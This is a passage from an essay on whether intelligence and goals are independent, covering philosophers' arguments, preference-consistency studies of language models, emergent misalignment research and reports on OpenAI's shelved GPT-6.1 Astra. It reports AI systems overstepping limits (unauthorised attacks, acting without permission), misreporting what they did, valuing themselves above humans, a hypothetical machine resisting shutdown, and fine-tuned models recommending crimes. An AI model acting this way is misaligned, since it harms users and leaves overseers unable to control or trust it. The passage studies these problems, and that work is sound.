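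Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that no definition of intelligence is neutral. The word both describes and praises, as "healthy" does, so anyone who defines it has to decide which abilities deserve praise. They also think that developers who regard intelligence as purely a means of achieving goals may build machines that pursue the goals people give them without questioning those goals. The researchers want us to consider building machines that could disagree with people about final goals and help them decide what is worth doing.

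They connect this with the American philosopher John Dewey, who regarded democracy as a way for a society to use its intelligence. One of their examples is a study of village groups that managed forests in India and Nepal. Women were the main users of the forests, but many groups allowed only one member from each household, usually a man, and met when women were busy at home. A group like this may carry out its plans very well and still have the wrong plans, because the people who use the forest most can't object to them.

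This is a good reason to want goals that people can challenge, but it doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis. Under the broader definition, a brilliant planner with a terrible goal counts as less intelligent, but it can still carry out its plans just as well. A machine that can dissent might also dissent from a good goal, so this ability is valuable only if the machine judges goals by a good standard. It might refuse to help build a weapon because it cares about the victims, but it might also refuse to let us turn it off because it hasn't finished a game of Go.

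Other writers keep the narrow definition of intelligence and use another word for good judgement about goals. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) calls it wisdom, and treats intelligence as the ability to pursue a goal and wisdom as the ability to judge whether the goal is worth pursuing. It rejects the idea that wisdom is only intelligence with more computing power and better data. It admits that wisdom is harder to measure, since there are benchmarks for intelligence but at best a collection of cases for wisdom. Armstrong kept the word "intelligence" for the narrow sense, though he thought it had too many associations and that "efficiency" would be a better word.

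These writers could all agree about what a machine can do and still describe it differently. Suppose it cures cancer, wins elections for its favoured candidates and covers a continent with paperclip factories. Armstrong could call it highly efficient, *Architectural Wisdom* could call it intelligent but unwise, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could say it lacked an important kind of intelligence. These disagreements are about words, but the words may influence what developers try to build.

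### The argument without the word

If the problem is that "intelligence" changes its meaning, we can state the argument without using it:

1. People may build a machine that is much better than humans at science, persuasion, hacking and military planning, and they may be unable to control it.
2. Such a machine could have a final goal that would lead it to kill us.
3. Therefore, building such a machine would risk human extinction.

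Müller and Cannon's charge doesn't apply to this version, because both premises are about the same list of abilities. But their criticism still matters, because the new second premise needs more support than a definition. In the original argument, Bostrom's definition of intelligence made the orthogonality thesis seem almost obvious, since skill at finding means doesn't require any particular end. Now someone has to argue that a machine with all the listed abilities could keep a deadly goal. The best arguments for this are that the same predictions can serve any goal and that an agent normally judges a new goal by its present one.

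Müller and Cannon accept that very capable instrumental AI could cause enormous damage if people designed or used it badly. They say this would be a different problem from superintelligence and would need a different kind of control. The difference matters to engineers, but a machine that could defeat us militarily would be dangerous whether or not we called it superintelligent.

Also, the second premise is only that the machine could have a deadly goal. If nearly all such machines would change their goals for the better, the argument would be sound but much less worrying. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* draws from the orthogonality thesis and related claims the modest conclusion that, before we deploy a highly capable system, we shouldn't be extremely confident that it won't pursue dangerous instrumental goals.

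The real dispute is therefore whether a machine with a pointless final goal would change it if it understood every moral argument against it. People seem inclined to expect that it would. In nine studies with 3,895 participants in total, Myers and Everett found that people infer a machine's morality from its intelligence. In two of the studies, participants rated an AI much like current ones, then read about a breakthrough that quickly made it more intelligent. They then rated it as more moral, although they had read only about its intelligence.

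The expectation people report in these studies fits current AI systems fairly well. Myers and Everett report growing evidence that more capable models tend to agree better with human moral intuitions. But they attribute this mainly to developers' safety training and testing, and say that capable models without such training don't show the same agreement. If ability alone produced good goals, leaving out the safety training should make little difference. Someone who expects a superintelligent machine to discover morality for itself can reply that today's models aren't capable enough yet, but the good behaviour of models trained to behave well is not evidence that such a machine would.

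## Whether abilities and values can be separated in a system that learns

The machine that ran the steelworks could switch from making paperclips to making hospital beds because its goal was separate from its predictions. Language models don't have a separate part that holds their goals. The same training adjusts the same billions of numbers to make a model both more knowledgeable and more polite, so its abilities and values may be hard to separate. Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that no intelligence could cope with the real world if its abilities and values were separate.

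### Values as a filter

Heylighen starts with living things. He defines values broadly as systematic preferences, so even a bacterium that changes direction when food gets scarcer has them. An animal that spits out a bitter berry avoids a poison that might have killed it. Natural selection built up many such preferences and shaped the senses along with them, so our eyes pick out dangers and opportunities and mostly ignore the rest.

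He then argues that any intelligence needs values to determine what to ignore. A machine has to work out which facts and consequences matter without examining them all, which AI researchers call the frame problem. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, so there are about 30⁶⁰, or 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, too many for any computer to check. A language model that writes 500 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has even more possible answers, 10²⁰⁰⁰.

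According to Heylighen, language models absorb human values along with human knowledge. They learn to continue texts plausibly, and people mostly write things that their readers will find both true and acceptable. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will choose something like "evil" and practically never "OK". If asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production, it will propose steps that make sense to people, which excludes feeding humans into the factory. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

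### Good values or any values

The frame problem is real, but it shows only that an agent needs some way to tell what is relevant. A burglar and a fire inspector can walk through the same building, ignore almost everything in it and notice different things. A cat's values guide its attention as well as a mouse's do, and Heylighen himself says that natural selection promotes selfishness. *Mammalian Value Systems* describes a hypothetical household robot that cooks the family pet because it is nutritious. The robot has narrowed the possibilities to a relevant ingredient, and lacks only the value that would rule out the pet.

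Heylighen also argues that a single goal, such as making paperclips, is too rigid to guide an agent through the world, because the agent would have to list every possible obstacle, from termites and rust to meteorites, plan for each one and check the plans against one another. But a paperclip company deals with termites when it finds them, without planning for every obstacle in advance. The same reasoning would imply that nobody could have eradicated smallpox, since that goal also had endless possible obstacles.

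An agent with a very simple goal can also learn what to pay attention to. AlphaGo Zero learned which moves were worth considering from only the results of games against itself. The world is messier than a Go board, so this doesn't prove that a machine could learn as much from counting paperclips. But a paperclip maker could learn thousands of rules of thumb about steel prices, rust and customers, and value them only as means to more paperclips.

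The argument is stronger for language models, which do learn from people. But people also write crime novels and propaganda, and a model that predicts all kinds of text well must be able to continue these too. It therefore learns about many sets of values, and something else has to determine which of them guide its answers.

Heylighen partly accepts that a system can have knowledge without good values. He wants developers to train models on moral principles and to test whether users can get round the safeguards. These precautions would be unnecessary if knowledge always came with good values. He also accepts that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the boss with, and he warns that AI agents able to copy themselves could evolve values that conflict with ours.

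### Neither independent nor bound to converge

In her 2024 post *The Obliqueness Thesis*, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, formerly of MIRI, argues that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without leading all agents to the same ones. She rejects both the view that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases, which she calls diagonality, and a strong form of the orthogonality thesis found on Arbital, which says that creating an intelligent agent with a given goal is no harder than pursuing the goal itself.

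Taylor interprets the strong form in terms of program length. If intelligence and goals are separate, the program for an agent should be about as long as the program for its intelligence plus the program for its goal. Suppose the intelligence takes 1,000,000 bits and two possible goals take 10,000 bits each. An agent with either goal should then need about 1,010,000 bits. But if one of the goals mostly uses concepts that the intelligence already contains, it might add only 2,000 bits. An agent with that goal would have a shorter program, so she would expect it to arise more often.

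Taylor's argument from changing concepts starts with the fact that an agent has to express its goal in terms of things it believes exist. As it learns more, it may find that some of them don't. In the late eighteenth century, for example, many chemists thought heat was a fluid called caloric. Suppose someone had built a machine to collect as much caloric as possible. Once it learned that there was no such fluid, it could aim for high temperatures or for large amounts of thermal energy. These goals differ, since a spark is much hotter than a lake but contains far less energy. The old goal doesn't settle which to choose, so learning the truth about heat forces the machine to choose a new goal. Taylor thinks paperclips, too, are natural to care about at roughly human intelligence but would seem less natural to a mind that thought in terms of more advanced physics.

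A defender of orthogonality could reply that the machine keeps its goal and only translates it into the terms of its new theory. This is easy when the new theory just adds detail to the old one. Taylor compares the harder cases to learning that a house has more rooms than its plan shows, and that they connect differently. We can then match the old plan to a correct one only by distorting it. We could look for the translation with the least distortion, but she thinks any way of measuring distortion would itself be a preference. Wei Dai objected in the comments that someone might still discover a general method for carrying goals from one set of concepts to another. He called the failure to find one so far very weak evidence that none exists.

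Even if Taylor is right, the caloric machine only has to choose among possible successors to its old goal, and it doesn't come to care about people. A paperclip maker might likewise have to decide whether a clip one molecule wide counts, and we could be in danger whatever it decided. Taylor does not claim that superintelligent machines would be good, and she told one reader that something like a paperclip maker seemed possible. She guessed that intelligence and values are about 3 degrees apart, where 90 would mean fully independent, but admitted it was unclear what the figure measured. Another reader suspected the angle was more like 60.

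### What choices reveal

Taylor also argues that we often can't tell an agent's beliefs and values apart by watching what it does. For example, Ann thinks there is a one in three chance of rain and considers getting soaked four times as bad as carrying an umbrella on a dry day. Counting the dry-day nuisance as a loss of 1, her expected loss is 1/3 × 4, or 1.33, if she leaves the umbrella at home and 2/3 × 1, or 0.67, if she takes it. Ben thinks the chance of rain is one in two and considers getting soaked only twice as bad, so his expected losses are 1 and 0.5. For both of them, the expected loss from leaving the umbrella is twice that from taking it, so both take it.

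Taylor doubts that values stay fixed as an agent learns, because its beliefs change and the same choices can reflect different mixtures of beliefs and values. She regards this as one of her weaker arguments. An agent may have separate values even if observers have difficulty telling them from its beliefs. But that difficulty is a problem for anyone who studies the values of language models by asking them to choose.

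### More capable models and more consistent preferences

Taylor expects intelligent agents to have more consistent preferences than unintelligent ones, because inconsistent agents lose out, like the one that paid to swap fruit in a circle. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found this pattern in 23 language models. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred. They also swapped the order of the options, in case a model favoured whichever came first.

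A model's preferences are circular if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If it chose at random, its preferences would be circular for a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because 2 of the 8 possible combinations of choices form a circle. In the largest models, this happened less than 1 percent of the time. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test made up of exam-style questions, had fewer circular preferences.

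Mazeika and colleagues then checked whether a single scale of value could reproduce each model's choices. They gave every outcome x an average value μₓ and a variance σₓ², which allows for some inconsistency. The probability that a model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. If x has an average value of 1, y has an average value of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84 percent of the time. The scale fitted the choices of larger models better. This is a problem for Heylighen, who holds that the many values in a language model cannot be reduced to one such scale.

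Later studies partly support each side. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, and the fitted scales predicted new choices with 94 percent accuracy on average. But as its title suggests, a model's stated preferences may not affect how it behaves. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) therefore examined choices between real tasks instead of statements about imagined outcomes, and again found that more capable models had more consistent preferences.

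In support of Heylighen, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that a model's preferences shift with the setting in which people use it. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate numerically what a person would want. Someone who would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock should pay $10 to exchange the clock for the lamp, but the models' answers departed so far from such rules that no single scale could reproduce the answers. The models were judging another person's wants, so the results are weaker evidence about the models' own.

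Consistent preferences need not be good ones. A model that always chose paperclips over people would have no circular preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found cases in which models valued themselves above humans, despite developers' efforts to control the models' behavior. They also retrained a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias even in situations outside the training. Ability therefore seems related to how consistent a model's preferences are, while their content still depends on its training.

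### Narrow training and broad changes

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on code with security flaws that the users had not asked for. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes how, after 6,000 examples of such code, a model would praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) explains that training on secure code, or on flawed code that the prompts presented as educational, did not have the same effect.

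This supports Heylighen and Taylor in one way, because training on code changed how the model treated people, which should not have happened if its skills and values were separate. But the educational version supports the other side. Both kinds of training taught a model to write flawed code, yet only one made it malicious, so much the same skill could go with different conduct.

The experiment shows which combinations of ability and conduct training tends to produce, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about which combinations are possible. One capable and malicious model would show that this combination is possible, even if a thousand other capable models were kind. But malicious answers to a list of questions don't establish that a model has a malicious final goal.

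The effect is also less general than it first seemed. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley's rate of 20 percent came from eight questions chosen afterwards for their interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 percent. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tried 12 freely available models, training each twice on flawed code and twice on secure code. They gave the models 240 sentences to complete. In one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, a DeepSeek model trained on secure code had the speaker end the friendship, while the version trained on flawed code had the speaker track the person down with a gun.

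Only two of the 12 models showed the effect both times, and three more showed it once. The two that showed it both times each had more than 200 billion parameters, and across the study the correlation between the effect and model size was 0.67. Larger models are usually more capable, so the more capable models in this experiment tended to be easier to corrupt.

Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the models learned to write flawed code before they became misaligned. In one run, the DeepSeek model had learned 93 percent of the task after 8 of about 40 steps, and its conduct got worse only after that. In five of the seven runs where the model became misaligned, stopping early prevented this while keeping at least 90 percent of the skill. This didn't work when they trained models to give reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, and stopping early enough to prevent this always left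 them with less than 90 percent of the skill. Whether we can separate an ability from bad conduct therefore depends on the ability. Giving reckless medical advice is already a way of harming people, while writing flawed code has little to do with harming them directly.

Other kinds of data can also have strong effects. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on risky financial material, and its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 percent. According to *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), even outdated bird classifications can change the identity a model seems to adopt. It also cites Minder and colleagues, who object that training on narrow data alone is unrealistic and recommend mixing in harmless examples.

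One explanation is that the models already contain a bad character and the training brings it out. A network represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers, and researchers can look for patterns in these numbers that go with certain kinds of behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a pattern that existed before fine-tuning and was common to four unrelated kinds of training data. Blocking it during training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding it to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time. We might expect these results if the model had learned from the villains in its texts as well as the heroes.

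A single bad character may not explain everything, though. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice make directly harmful recommendations. It also says researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, internal tests found the model better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set. It sometimes continued without asking permission, or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1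 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that in some tests the model did not accurately report what it had done.

Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a similar pattern in the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In simulated tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorised attack through software its targets relied on. It did this in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra sometimes worked out that an action was outside its permitted scope and took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

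If capability alone were enough to give a model the intended aims, the more capable model should have stayed within its limits at least as reliably as the older one. The comparison is imperfect. An older model may commit fewer attacks only because it is worse at them, and the institute noted that awareness of being in a simulation may have influenced GPT-6 Astra's behaviour.

The reports also don't show that either Astra model had a final goal of its own. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been pursuing the user's task too single-mindedly. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised actions. GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to give up when a task became difficult. Persistence is useful until the next step is unauthorised, and developers seem to have to train a model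 separately to stop and ask at that point.
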